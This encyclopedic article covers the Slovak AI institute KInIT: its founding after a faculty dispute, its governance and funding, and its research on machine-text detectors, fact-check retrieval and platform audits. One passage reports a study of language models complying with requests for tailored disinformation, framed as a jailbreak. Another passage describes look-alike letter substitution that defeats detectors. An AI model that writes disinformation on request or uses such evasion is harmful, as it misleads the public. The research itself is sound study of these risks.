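# The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT): founding, funding and research

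## How the institute was founded, who governs it and who pays for it

The Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) is a private non-profit research institute in Bratislava, Slovakia. It groups its artificial intelligence research under web and user data (including false information online), human language, green energy, information security, and ethics. The institute is named after Wolfgang von Kempelen, an eighteenth-century inventor from Bratislava who built a speaking machine and a supposed chess-playing automaton that was operated by a person hidden inside.

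Much of the institute's work concerns large language models, AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can write and classify text. The institute says it specialises in low-resource AI, which works where data, labels or computing power are scarce. KInIT's *lorAI*, the announcement of its largest project, lists Slovak among the languages with too little text for high-quality applications.

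More than 120 people, including interns and doctoral students, worked at KInIT at the end of 2025. KInIT's *2025 Report* gives this as the equivalent of 96.75 full-time posts, up from 24 when the institute began. Most figures on the institute's staff and money come from its own annual reports.

### The dispute at the informatics faculty

KInIT grew out of a conflict at the informatics faculty of the Slovak University of Technology (FIIT STU). Mária Bieliková, a computer scientist, was the faculty's dean until Ivan Kotuliak succeeded her after an election in 2019. On 9 January 2020, Kotuliak fired her with immediate effect. She was a candidate in the faculty's academic senate election, due a week later, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Internationally recognised IT expert fired from university* (2020).

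Protests and a petition followed. According to a notice on the faculty's website, marusincova's *Tlačové vyhlásenie* (2020), the rector, Kotuliak, Bieliková and the heads of two university bodies agreed on 14 January that the dean would cancel the dismissal to lower the tension. Bieliková still declined to return because "the faculty has a problem with democracy", as The Slovak Spectator (2020) quoted her. By then 31 employees were demanding Kotuliak's resignation and threatening to strike from 17 February, the first day of the summer semester. Some of them did strike, until the pandemic ended the strike.

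On 23 June, 26 academics announced in an open letter to students that they would leave as of September. In The Slovak Spectator's (2020) translation, they wrote that they could no longer fight "such an unequal match" with their opponent. The public broadcaster RTVS (2020) reported that eight of the 26 had lost their posts and 18 had resigned in protest.

Kotuliak, the dean, gave a different account. In the first response, FIIT STU's *Stanovisko vedenia fakulty k výpovediam zamestnancov* (2020), he recalled that ten employees had said a year earlier that they would leave and had then changed their minds. He argued that resignations and repeated threats endangered the students' right to an education. In a statement by FIIT STU (2020) on 1 July, he described the departures as the culmination of problems that went back many years and that others now blamed on him. He had declined to extend six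 contracts, after which nine more full-time employees decided to leave. Four others who had announced that they would leave stayed.

The rector, Miroslav Fikar, asked the university's academic senate on 13 July to approve Kotuliak's removal as dean. Fikar cited the dismissal of Bieliková and the hiring of many new employees before the faculty's senate election. Kotuliak replied that both steps were lawful and within a dean's powers. According to the senate's minutes, *Zápisnica č. 7 z mimoriadneho zasadnutia Akademického senátu Slovenskej technickej univerzity* (2020), the chair read out a letter supporting the dean from 59 faculty employees, and a student read one in favour of removal. In the secret ballot, 18 senators voted to remove Kotuliak, 13 voted against and three abstained. He stayed because removal needed 23 votes, a majority of all members rather than of the 34 present.

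Counts of the departures vary by source and date. In a statement after the vote, FIIT STU (2020) said that 15 of the 29 employees whose contracts ran out on 30 June were leaving. Kotuliak added that even if everyone who had announced a departure left, the faculty would have about as many teachers and researchers as in January 2019. Lukáš Šoltés, the acting vice-dean for studies, said that teaching for the next semester was ready. By October, The Slovak Spectator (2020) was reporting that more than 30 teachers had left and that fewer students were registering. Responsibility was also disputed, and Fikar's opponents in the university blamed the rector for the conflict rather than the dean.

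### From the faculty to a private institute

Bieliková proposed the institute to companies, including some where people already knew her from the faculty. Their managers described this in interviews that KInIT published for its fifth anniversary. Palo Luka, chief operating officer of the Slovak cybersecurity company ESET, recalled that one presentation and a discussion persuaded its board and owner. Tatra banka, a large Slovak bank, agreed within 24 hours, according to its chief information officer, Martin Kubík. Michaela Benedigová of the communications agency Seesame had taught at the faculty and had helped Bieliková deal with the media during the dispute.

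The institute was legally established on 9 September 2020 and began work on 1 October. The launch announcement from the biometrics company Innovatrics, *Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies, an International Private Research Lab*, lists five companies that fund the institute: ESET, Tatra banka, Seesame, Innovatrics and the software company Softec.

The founders wrote in *Kempelenov inštitút ako urýchľovač inovácií výskumného ekosystému* (2022) that they borrowed the design from Germany, where more than a hundred research institutes combine private and public money. The nearest model was DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 1988 and is funded through projects. Before 2020, Slovakia had no independent institute doing basic research with private money. It also lacked the regular state funding that Germany provides. German federal and state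 governments covered 30% of the 2022 budget of Fraunhofer, a large applied research organisation. KInIT received a single payment from the Slovak education ministry, equal to 7% of its resources in 2021. The founders argue that Germany's wealth does not explain the gap, because Bulgaria promised its own new institute, INSAIT, 100 million dollars over ten years.

### Who controls it

KInIT is legally an interest association of legal persons, a Slovak form of non-profit that has members but no owners. Organisations that receive public money in Slovakia must disclose in a public register who ultimately owns or controls them. The law firm Jakubek & Partners examined KInIT for that register in August 2023, and its *Verifikačný dokument* (2023) is the best outside account of how KInIT is controlled.

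The founding members are ESET, Innovatrics, Seesame and Tatra banka. Softec has been a donor from the beginning but is not a founding member. Members hold no shares, cannot sell their membership and receive no part of any surplus, which the institute may spend only on its own activities. The four founders are also "permanent members" and have equal votes. In 2023 there were also two ordinary members, each limited to 4% of the vote, which left each founder with 23%.

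The permanent members elect the board of trustees, which has seven seats, at least a fifth of them for employees' representatives. The board approves the institute's plans, can change its statutes, supervises the management and chooses the director general from among its members. Richard Marko, ESET's chief executive, chairs the board, and Kubík of Tatra banka is his deputy. Ján Lunter of Innovatrics and Peter Morávek of Softec hold two more seats. Morávek joined recently; Benedigová of Seesame was still on the board in 2025. The other three members work for KInIT: Bieliková, who is director general, her deputy Marián Šimko, and Jakub Šimko, who leads a research team.

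The register names Bieliková and Marián Šimko as the institute's beneficial owners because they are top managers. Slovak law treats top managers as beneficial owners when no individual meets the tests for ownership or control, and the lawyers found nobody who did.

### Income since 2021

KInIT sorts its income into basic funding, grants and work with industry. Basic funding is not tied to a project and currently comes mainly from company donations. The shares below cover only cash, not free or discounted services.

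| Year | Basic funding (mainly donations) | Grants | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.6% | 0.6% | 7.8% |
| 2022 | 75.8% | 11.8% | 12.4% |
| 2023 | 49.2% | 33.8% | 17.0% |
| 2024 | 40.5% | 41.2% | 18.3% |
| 2025 | 24.4% | 58.7% | 16.9% |

The founders had planned to get a third of KInIT's income each from donations, grants and industry. Morávek remembers Bieliková explaining that a German institute had needed 15 to 20 years to get near that ratio. KInIT came closest in 2024, its fourth full year, then moved away from it as the share from grants grew. Donations fell faster than management expected. KInIT's *2024 Report* had forecast a 30% share for 2025. Industry has never supplied much more than half of its intended third. Some of that is public money, because it includes trial projects for companies under Hopero, an EU-backed advice centre that KInIT coordinates, and the European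 Commission refunds part of their cost.

The percentages do not show whether donors have been giving less, because the annual reports give a total in euros only for 2021. KInIT put its costs that year at €1.4 million, including free services. If income roughly matched costs, cash donations came to a little under €1.2 million, probably including the ministry's one-off payment.

Later income totals cannot be calculated from KInIT's published figures. It reported that industry income rose by 35% and grant income by 102% in 2024. Given the shares in the table, the industry figure implies that total income grew by about 25%, but the grant figure implies about 66%. The 2025 report is also inconsistent. It gives 16 companies supporting basic research on one page and 11 supporters on another, and puts donations at 24.4% in the table but 26% in the summary.

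Donations in 2025 would have matched those of 2021 in euros if total income had grown 3.75 times in between. Staff numbers give a rough idea of that growth, because salaries make up most of the institute's costs (85.7% in 2025). Staff grew by a factor of about 3.4, from an average of just under 29 full-time posts in 2021. So the companies may well be giving about as much as they did at the start, even though the institute has grown.

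### lorAI, the largest grant

A European Union grant will shape KInIT's finances until 2031. The institute prepared a first bid for an EU-funded centre of excellence in 2021 and succeeded in 2024 under Teaming for Excellence, a competitive scheme within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. The project, lorAI (short for "low resource AI"), runs from 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2031, according to CERTAIN's partner page *lorAI*. Its purpose is to build up the institute itself. *Establishing a Centre of Excellence for low-resource AI in Slovakia*, the EU's project record on CORDIS, describes three lines of work: training people, research on low-resource AI (chiefly in language and energy), and passing results on to companies.

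The EU is contributing €14 million to the whole consortium, according to ESET (2025). The Slovak part is €10.9 million, according to KInIT, which is the only Slovak partner. Spread evenly over six years, that is about €1.8 million a year, more than the institute's total spending in 2021. ESET has promised €3 million of its own, or €500,000 a year.

The foreign partners are DFKI, the Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Greece, and ADAPT, an Irish centre for digital content technology that brings together seven universities. By subtraction, they share about €3.1 million, an average of some €170,000 a year each. That fits their mostly advisory role. In the first year they helped KInIT find weak points in how it runs its research, and KInIT began sending staff abroad under an exchange programme. KInIT and its partners have also written papers and applied for grants together.

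The grant requires co-financing, which KInIT expects from the education ministry, but neither KInIT nor ESET gives an amount. In its 2025 report, KInIT thanks Programme Slovakia, the national programme for spending EU regional funds, for supporting the project, but gives no sum or payment date. It is unclear whether the ministry has paid its share. This matters because KInIT has received only one small direct payment from the state in the past.

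### How independent is it?

KInIT describes itself as independent. It is plainly independent of the university and the state, but its independence from the companies is less clear. They supply about a quarter of its income and hold four of the seven board seats. The permanent members, all of them companies, also elect the other three trustees. The companies kept their board majority as donations fell from nine-tenths of income to a quarter.

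A single company had at most 23% of the members' votes in 2023 and has one vote in seven on the board, and no company can take money out. Most of the research now runs on grants that outside evaluators award for work described in advance. In their 2022 article, the founders fairly described the managers on the board as a source of experience and a check on the institute's decisions.

A more practical concern is that KInIT's first ethical assessments of commercial products, in 2021, were of products from two of its founders, Innovatrics and Tatra banka, each with a seat on the board. Nothing in the annual reports suggests that either company influenced the outcome, but annual reports would be unlikely to mention it. An outsider would want to see such assessments published in full.

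Company donations also cover the part of project costs that grant schemes often expect KInIT to pay itself, as well as expenses while it waits for reimbursements, which can arrive months after it requests them. If the donors left, KInIT would lose a quarter of its income and might have trouble carrying out the grants that provide most of the rest. According to CORDIS's project record, lorAI's governance guarantees autonomy and a diversified budget protects against disruption. In 2025 the budget became less diversified, with grants alone making up 58.7%.

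Kubík had worried early on that the institute would keep relying on the same four companies. He now wants to see it replace about a quarter of its projects every year without stress, which he says "is yet to come". The first real test began in 2025, when seven projects ended. Four of them were from KInIT's first round of Horizon Europe grants, including vera.ai, which built tools against disinformation. Of the 30 research grants KInIT worked on that year, 11 came from Slovakia's Recovery and Resilience Plan, which is temporary.

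Kubík and Lunter also want more research to end up in companies' products. Kubík would like to be able to point to a patent or a result that helped a Slovak firm. The institute's figures for 2025 partly support him. Of its 45 collaborations with industry, 39 were trial projects or consultations, some of them for public bodies, and six were long-term. Morávek is concerned about 2031. He said a large project has "large gravity", and he hopes KInIT can remain stable when one ends. He would also like younger people to take over some of Bieliková's responsibilities.

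KInIT has so far set out a general direction for its funding rather than a detailed plan. In its 2024 report it committed to keeping its current donations and rebalancing its three sources of income. It also expects lorAI to leave behind a centre with a long-term financial model. Rebalancing would require much more paid work from industry, whose share slipped in 2025, or new money from the state, which has yet to show that it will contribute every year. When lorAI ends, KInIT will have to replace about €1.8 million a year from the EU, plus ESET's half million unless the company renews it.

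## Controlled tests of language models and disinformation detectors

KInIT reports that its researchers had 56 scientific papers accepted in 2025, more than half with co-authors abroad. Several of the papers on language and disinformation present controlled tests, in which researchers compare methods using the same set of texts and the same scoring rule, together known as a benchmark.

The EU project DisAI supported part of this work. KInIT (2023) announced it in February 2023 as a three-year project under Twinning, a Horizon Europe scheme that pairs an institute with more experienced foreign partners. KInIT coordinated the project, which ended in 2025, with DFKI, CERTH and the University of Copenhagen as partners. According to CORDIS's *KI-Forschung kann bei der Bekämpfung von Falschmeldungen helfen*, the project aimed to strengthen KInIT's research on language technology against disinformation,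 including in low-resource languages such as Slovak. CORDIS lists lorAI and DisAI-AMPLIFIED, which Slovakia's recovery plan funds until 2026, as projects that continue this work. Other grants, including vera.ai, funded several of the studies below.

### How a detector works

A machine-generated text detector gives each text a score that estimates whether an AI model or a person wrote it. Ready-made statistical detectors need no training examples. They run the text through a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, and check how probable the actual next word was. Language models tend to pick likely words, so a text with few surprising words looks more like machine writing. Binoculars, a well-known detector of this kind, uses two related models to compare how surprising the text is with how surprising a machine's own word choices would be.

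Other ready-made detectors are classifiers that their developers trained on different texts. In fine-tuning, researchers train an existing multilingual model on human-written and machine-generated texts from the setting where they want to use it. The model learns whatever separates the two groups, which may include features that have little to do with authorship, such as length.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are machine-written. A detector that catches 90% of machine texts and falsely flags 5% of human ones would correctly flag 90 posts and wrongly flag 45, so a third of the flagged posts would be by people. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were machine-written, the same detector would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag about 50.

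Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A detector with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms if its threshold is badly set.

### MultiSocial and CEAID

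Most earlier detection research covered English and longer texts such as news articles. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 472,097 social media texts in 22 languages. About 58,000 are human posts from Telegram, X, Gab, Discord and WhatsApp. Seven language models produced the rest by paraphrasing those posts in three rounds. A propagandist using a model may not start from a post that someone has already written.

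Macko and Kopal (2025), in *CEAID*, narrowed the question to seven Central European languages: Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. They combined texts from MultiSocial with news articles from an older benchmark and balanced the number of texts across languages, which makes comparisons fairer. Slovak and Slovenian had too few social media texts for training, so they appear only in the test data.

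The table gives the AUC of the best detector of each type. No fine-tuned detector in it had seen Slovak during this training.

| Type of detector | MultiSocial, all languages | MultiSocial, Slovak | CEAID, all languages | CEAID, Slovak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Ready-made, statistical | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Ready-made, classifier | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

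Fine-tuned detectors clearly performed best, even when they were built on small models. The weakest of the seven in MultiSocial scored 0.95, and three of the five ready-made classifiers did worse than guessing.

Fine-tuned detectors also worked fairly well on new languages, especially after training on more than one. Detectors trained only on English Telegram posts averaged 0.87 across the languages tested but scored 0.73 on Chinese. When Macko and colleagues split the same amount of training text between English, Spanish and Russian, the average rose to 0.91 and the Chinese score to 0.86. In CEAID, which compared 31 combinations of training languages, every detector trained on a single language ranked in the bottom ten. Similarity between languages was a poor predictor of how well a detector would work on a new one. Training on Croatian alone gave a score of 0.86 on neighbouring Slovenian,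 while training on Polish alone gave 0.95.

The detectors' scores depended on which platforms were used for training and testing. Detectors trained on Discord scored 0.82 on posts from X, while those trained on Telegram scored 0.95. Posts from Gab were the hardest to classify, and Macko and colleagues suspect this is because of the platform's vulgar and hateful content.

It is harder to judge how well detectors work on text from new language models. Macko and colleagues left texts by Google's Gemini out of the training data, and scores on them fell only slightly, but these were still paraphrased posts from the same platforms. When they tried news articles from a model that the detectors had not seen, ready-made statistical detectors sometimes did better than fine-tuned ones. Someone trying to catch a new campaign may well face both a new model and a new kind of text.

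Deliberately disguising text can also weaken detectors. Macko and Kopal replaced letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. The AUC of their best fine-tuned detector fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but that of another fine-tuned detector fell from 0.95 to 0.52, about the level of guessing. The AUC of Fast-DetectGPT, a statistical detector, fell from 0.80 to 0.08, which means it usually ranked human texts as more machine-like than machine-generated ones. Paraphrasing by a second model weakened the fine-tuned detectors only slightly.

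### Will models write tailored disinformation?

In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues tested whether six language models would write English news articles supporting false stories about health and politics. Some requests also asked that the article appeal to a particular audience, such as students or European conservatives. The researchers collected 2,268 articles in the second half of 2024 and kept the exact requests private to limit misuse.

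Google's Gemma 2 refused about two-thirds of the requests. The other five models refused 7% or less, with OpenAI's GPT-4o refusing about 1%. Models refused less often when asked to tailor the article to an audience. The paper gives refusal rates of 5.2% without tailoring and 3.5% with the most detailed tailoring, but these figures match its other counts only if they are shares of all 2,268 articles. As shares of each type of request, they are about 15.6% and 10.5%.

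Zugecova and colleagues conclude that personalisation works as a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, but their evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. Gemma produced most of the refusals, so the average mainly reflects that one model. The researchers also acknowledge that another factor, such as the request's length, could explain the drop in refusals.

Tailoring made the articles only slightly harder to detect. Three detectors caught 91% of the untailored articles on average and 88% of the most tailored ones, and the best detector caught over 99% of both. Other language models judged how well each article suited its audience. Their average scores agreed fairly well with those of five human raters on a sample of 109 articles (correlation 0.76). The researchers did not measure whether the articles would persuade anyone. Zugecova and colleagues cite the argument that the hard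 part of a disinformation campaign is reaching people, and that text generation does little to solve this problem.

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, January 2026) extended the test to short posts in ten languages for Mastodon, Telegram and X. Sixteen models with freely downloadable weights wrote 17,280 texts, half of them meant to support a false story and half to argue against it. Refusal messages appeared in 19% of the English texts but only 9% of the Slovak ones. Newer models also seemed to refuse less often. The rate was 32% for the larger Llama 3.1 and 1% for its successor, Llama 3.3. These figures are not comparable with those of the first study, because half the requests here were for something useful.

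The models were much better at this in English. About a quarter of the texts meant to be in Slovak did not match the language, and almost a third contained stray material such as leftover formatting. This gave smaller languages some protection, though probably not for long, since the newest models tested were also the best in every language. When asked for counter-arguments, the models produced about as many texts that agreed with the false story as disagreed with it. Macko suggests this may be because the request described the story in a way that favoured it.

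Detectors caught about 77% of the texts overall, and 56% of those from Gemma 3's largest version. After Macko removed refusals and faulty texts, detectors caught 93% of the posts that did not suit their platform and 67% of those that suited it best. Posts for X were the hardest to catch, probably because they had to be short. The test had no human-written posts of the same kind, so the false-alarm rate on such posts is unknown.

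### Newer models and live campaigns

All the models that generated text for these studies are older than those in use in December 2026. The models in MultiSocial include GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, which were already old when it appeared. It is not known whether its scores would hold for current models, but two later tests give some indication.

In a January 2026 study, Macko tested three fine-tuned detectors from KInIT's earlier work on a broad mixture of human and machine texts before using them. Their AUC was between 0.88 and 0.89, well below the 0.98 recorded on the benchmarks but far above Binoculars' 0.54.

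The second study, Ozaman's *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), is from Kazakhstan and tested detectors on Kazakh, another language that most detector developers have neglected. It covers more recent models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4, but uses different texts from KInIT's, so it doesn't retest KInIT's benchmarks. A fine-tuned version of mDeBERTa, a small model that KInIT also uses, ranked texts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. It still scored 0.984 on texts from models not included in its training data.

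The detector had problems when it had to classify texts as human or machine-written. At its default threshold, it flagged 7.6% of human passages, and 24.4% once Ozaman cut them to 50 words. One reason was that the machine texts in its training data tended to be shorter, so it had partly learned to treat short texts as machine-written. KInIT trains its detectors on short posts, so they may not have this fault. A stricter threshold nearly eliminated the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 47% of the texts from one Kazakh-built model and 63% from another.

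Ozaman also calculated the effect of such errors at a university. If 5% of submissions were machine-written, 93% of the flags from one widely downloaded English-trained detector would be against honest writers. The calculation is the same as in the illustration above, but the detector is much worse.

Ozaman's results suggest that fine-tuning still works on recent models, but that a good AUC does little to predict how a detector will perform in use. In a live campaign, operators may also edit the text by hand or switch models when posts start to disappear, and nobody knows beforehand what share of posts is machine-written. Macko and colleagues themselves advise against using MultiSocial for automated decisions about real posts. A benchmark also cannot show how much machine-written disinformation is in circulation, which KInIT has tried to measure separately.

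### Matching posts to existing fact-checks

A false story often reaches a new country after fact-checkers elsewhere have checked it. Claim retrieval finds the earlier fact-check, even if it is in another language. It does not depend on whether a person or a machine wrote the post.

A typical system turns every fact-checked claim in an archive into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with each new post and ranks the claims by how close their embeddings are to the post's. A language model then compares the post with the top claims, for example the first 30, and re-ranks them. Finally, a fact-checker decides whether any of them answers the post.

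Ramponi, Rovera and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual vs Crosslingual Retrieval of Fact-Checked Claims*, compared ways of doing this in 47 languages and 283 language pairs. Three of the four researchers work at Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Italy and one at KInIT. Their data came from MultiClaim, a collection of posts and matching fact-checks. KInIT researchers led its creation, and CORDIS lists it among DisAI's results. The table shows how often the right fact-check was among the first ten results when the researchers used the same embedding model throughout.

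| Method | All pairs | Post and fact-check in different languages |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| Fine-tuned, with random wrong matches | 81.3% | 65.8% |
| Fine-tuned, with similar wrong matches | 82.3% | 70.8% |
| Re-ranking by a language model | 83.2% | 72.8% |

Re-ranking did best and helped most where the languages differed. Fine-tuning did almost as well when the wrong matches in the training data were hard to tell from the right one. For a post about an abortion proposal in California, for instance, the model learns more from a wrong match about a similar proposal in Ohio than from one about vaccines. With stronger embedding models, re-ranking reached 86.1% for all pairs and 80.1% across languages.

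When a post and its fact-check were in different languages, the best system left the right fact-check out of its top ten results for about one post in five. Some of these may not be real failures, because fact-checkers rarely link their work across languages and the data may not record every correct match. On the other hand, the re-ranking tests searched at most 6,145 of the collection's 52,911 claims, partly because each test cost about $50. The averages also may not hold for every language pair, because English posts have matches in nearly all the languages, while Dutch and Romanian have few matches across languages.

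Language models can also judge whether a post and a claim match. In *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on this task in 20 languages. The models did well in languages with plenty of available text but poorly in the others, where translating the texts into English first helped.

### Working with few labelled examples

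People working with a small language often have to choose between using a large general model as it is and collecting examples to train a small one. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, a study that DisAI helped to fund, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) looked for the number of labelled examples a small model needs to match a large one. They tested eight models on eight text classification tasks, giving the small models more and more examples.

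On average, the small models needed about 100 examples, but the number varied widely by task. To match the best large model working from instructions alone, the best small one needed about 30 examples for sorting questions by type but 4,250 for answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. Tasks with only two possible answers generally needed more examples.

Results also vary by chance, for example with the choice of training examples. Pecher and colleagues therefore repeated the small models' training 100 times and required the small model's average score minus one standard deviation to beat the large model's average plus one standard deviation. Under this stricter test, the small models needed 100 to 200% more examples on average, or roughly 200 to 300 in total. In some tasks they never passed, even with all the available data.

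All eight datasets are in English, so these numbers are at best a rough guide for Slovak. The large models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, are also weak by December 2026 standards. A stronger general model would probably raise the break-even point, though the small model would still be cheaper to run.

Language models can write extra training texts when people can label only a few. Researchers from KInIT and DFKI tested this in 11 languages in *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin et al., 2025). They gave four models up to ten real examples of each category and had them write 100 new ones. They trained a small model on the synthetic texts and compared it with the same model trained on 100 real texts per category.

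On a 100-point scale, the synthetic data came within about 5 points of real data for recognising what a user wants from a virtual assistant. The gap was about 7 points for judging whether a text is positive or negative and 10 for identifying its topic. Examples in the target language generally helped, as did having the model check its own output and discard bad texts. With good instructions, smaller generating models did almost as well as larger ones.

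The gap also varied by language. In the virtual assistant task, it was 14 points for Welsh even with the best method. Anikina and colleagues did not test Slovak. For Slovenian, the only Slavic language in the study, the gap with the best method was 3 points in the virtual assistant task, 7 in judging sentiment and 8 in identifying topics.

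## Tools for fact-checkers and audits of social media platforms

Journalists can use one of KInIT's text detectors in their browsers through the Verification Assistant. The University of Sheffield and the media lab of the French news agency AFP built the assistant partly with money from vera.ai, a Horizon Europe project on disinformation that ended in 2025. It belongs to the Verification Plugin, an open-source Chrome extension with more than 140,000 users. CERTH and the research group GRIP at the University of Naples helped develop the plugin's image and video tools.

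KInIT also completed its work on VIGILANT in 2025. This Horizon Europe project developed tools for police forces that investigate disinformation linked to crime.

### The Verification Assistant

*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets users enter the address of an article or post, or upload a picture or video. The assistant extracts the text, images and links and sends them to several services at once. Some look up the website's record, while others look for persuasion techniques or subjective language. A KInIT service searches for earlier fact-checks of similar text.

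The detector comes from MULTITuDE, a 2023 news-article benchmark that KInIT researchers led. The researchers trained the detector on English, Spanish and Russian and tested it on six related languages, including Czech. The assistant splits a text into sentences and sorts them into four classes, from "highly likely human" to "highly likely machine generated". A gauge then shows a percentage for the whole text.

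The best model on MULTITuDE had an F1 score of 0.94 when larger groups of texts counted for more, but 0.85 when human and machine texts counted equally. F1 combines the share of machine texts that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. About nine-tenths of the test texts are machine-written, so the gap suggests that the detector is weaker on human writing, where a mistake means wrongly flagging a person's work as machine-written.

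The detector learned to separate human-written news articles from machine-written ones, and the articles had no labels for intent. Milner and colleagues therefore overstate what it can do when they describe it as detecting only machine text meant to mislead.

People also use the assistant much less than the plugin's user numbers suggest. It received 18,106 requests in 2025, or about 50 a day. Nearly 31% failed because the assistant could not extract the page, perhaps in some cases because the user had entered a wrong address. Seventy-two people at a fact-checking conference rated their satisfaction with it at an average of 3.56 out of 5. These figures do not measure how often the detector helped someone reach a correct verdict.

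### How much real disinformation is machine-written?

In *Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), KInIT researchers and colleagues in the United States used two fine-tuned detectors to look for machine-written text in existing collections of posts and news. The main collection was MultiClaim, the set of fact-checked posts described above, with about 25,000 texts for each year from 2021 to 2023. To limit false alarms, the researchers counted a text as machine-written only if one detector classified it as such with complete certainty and the other did not completely rule it out. In four languages they also ignored positive results from one detector, because it had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human-written texts in tests.

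The share of flagged texts rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in early 2024. It was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%). In a separate collection of posts on X about the US election, the share rose from 0.44% in January 2024 to 2.39% in early November.

These shares are about as large as the detectors' error rates. On the benchmarks, the combined method wrongly flagged between 0.25% and 5.8% of human texts. Macko and colleagues argue that at least 93% of the flagged texts are machine-written, because that was the lowest share they found among flagged texts on the benchmarks. But at least half of all texts in those benchmarks are machine-written, and the share in MultiClaim is probably much smaller, so the problem with the 1,000 posts above applies here too.

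On the MultiSocial benchmark, the method wrongly flagged 1.08% of human posts and caught about half of the machine-written ones. If it performed the same way on MultiClaim, the true share of machine-written posts in 2023 would be about 1.6%, and people would have written more than half of the flagged posts. False alarms could explain the whole 2021 figure.

The increase in the share of flagged posts since 2021 is better evidence of machine-generated text than the 2023 share itself. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same and the mix of languages and platforms was similar in both years, the increase implies that machines wrote or edited roughly 1 to 2% of the 2023 posts. Some of the flagged texts may be posts that people wrote themselves and had a model translate or polish.

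The data provide little evidence on whether disinformation contains more machine-generated text than other content. The method flagged 1.36% of MultiClaim posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those they had rated true, but the second figure represents only about six posts. Macko and colleagues found no sign that people use language models much more for disinformation than for legitimate purposes. All the data predate the models of the past two years.

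### How a sockpuppet audit works

Machine-written or not, a false story needs an audience, and on most platforms a recommendation system largely decides who sees it. Outsiders cannot inspect these systems, so researchers test how they respond to simulated users. In a sockpuppet audit:

1. Researchers create accounts and choose details such as age and location.
2. Bots operate the accounts and watch videos on a chosen topic, so that the platform learns an interest.
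3. The bots go through the recommendations and react as such a user might.
4. Software records everything the platform shows them.
5. Researchers label the content and compare it with what control accounts saw, or with what the same account saw earlier.

KInIT published an early audit of this kind, *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher et al., 2021). In March 2021, the audit's bots watched 40 videos promoting a false story, for up to 30 minutes each, and then 40 videos debunking it. The topics included vaccines and conspiracy theories about the 9/11 attacks. Ten bots ran on each topic and repeated a set of searches after every two videos.

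The researchers labelled each recommended video 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 if it did neither, then took the average. For search results, they gave more weight to higher places, so the weights for three results were one-half, one-third and one-sixth.

Watching debunking videos generally reduced the misinformation YouTube offered, although the effect varied by topic. In some cases no filter bubble had formed beforehand. The team also repeated parts of a 2019 audit by Hussein and colleagues, expecting to find less misinformation because YouTube had promised changes. Results were better for the moon landing and "chemtrails" but worse for vaccines and, in part, for 9/11.

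### Repeating earlier audits of TikTok

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tested whether such findings last. They tried to repeat audits by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024), and borrowed some measures from Mousavi and colleagues (2024). They examined how location, watching time, likes and follows affect recommendations. In January and February 2025 they ran 17 scenarios, usually with one bot that behaved in a particular way and one control. Each bot was meant to go through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

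Getting the audits to run took about nine person-months. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code did not work. TikTok's web pages had changed since those studies and changed again during the audit work. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. One of the original bots had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok banned five bots during the audit and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up.

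The results also differed from the earlier ones in several ways.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of feeds for identical accounts | 35% | 10% |
| Strongest influence on recommendations | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Effect of watching more than 75% of a video | Little extra | Strong when bots watched it four times |
| Share of videos matching the user's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

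The finding about watching is fairly weak because it rests on feeds that became only 1 to 2% less similar to the control's. When the team requested the accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing, and the same happened with ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may therefore have ignored those actions.

The measured effect of location on recommendations also depended on how closely hashtags had to match. It was very large under strict matching but much smaller when one shared or similar hashtag was enough.

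Mosnar and colleagues conclude that audit findings often hold only for a short time, but their evidence supports a more limited claim. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated some scenarios within the study, and their results differed mainly from those of an audit done more than three years earlier. They had also changed the bots' interests and corrected what they saw as mistakes in that audit, such as bots spending less time on videos they were supposed to like. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the difference came from TikTok's algorithm, its content or the new method.

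### The 2026 audits

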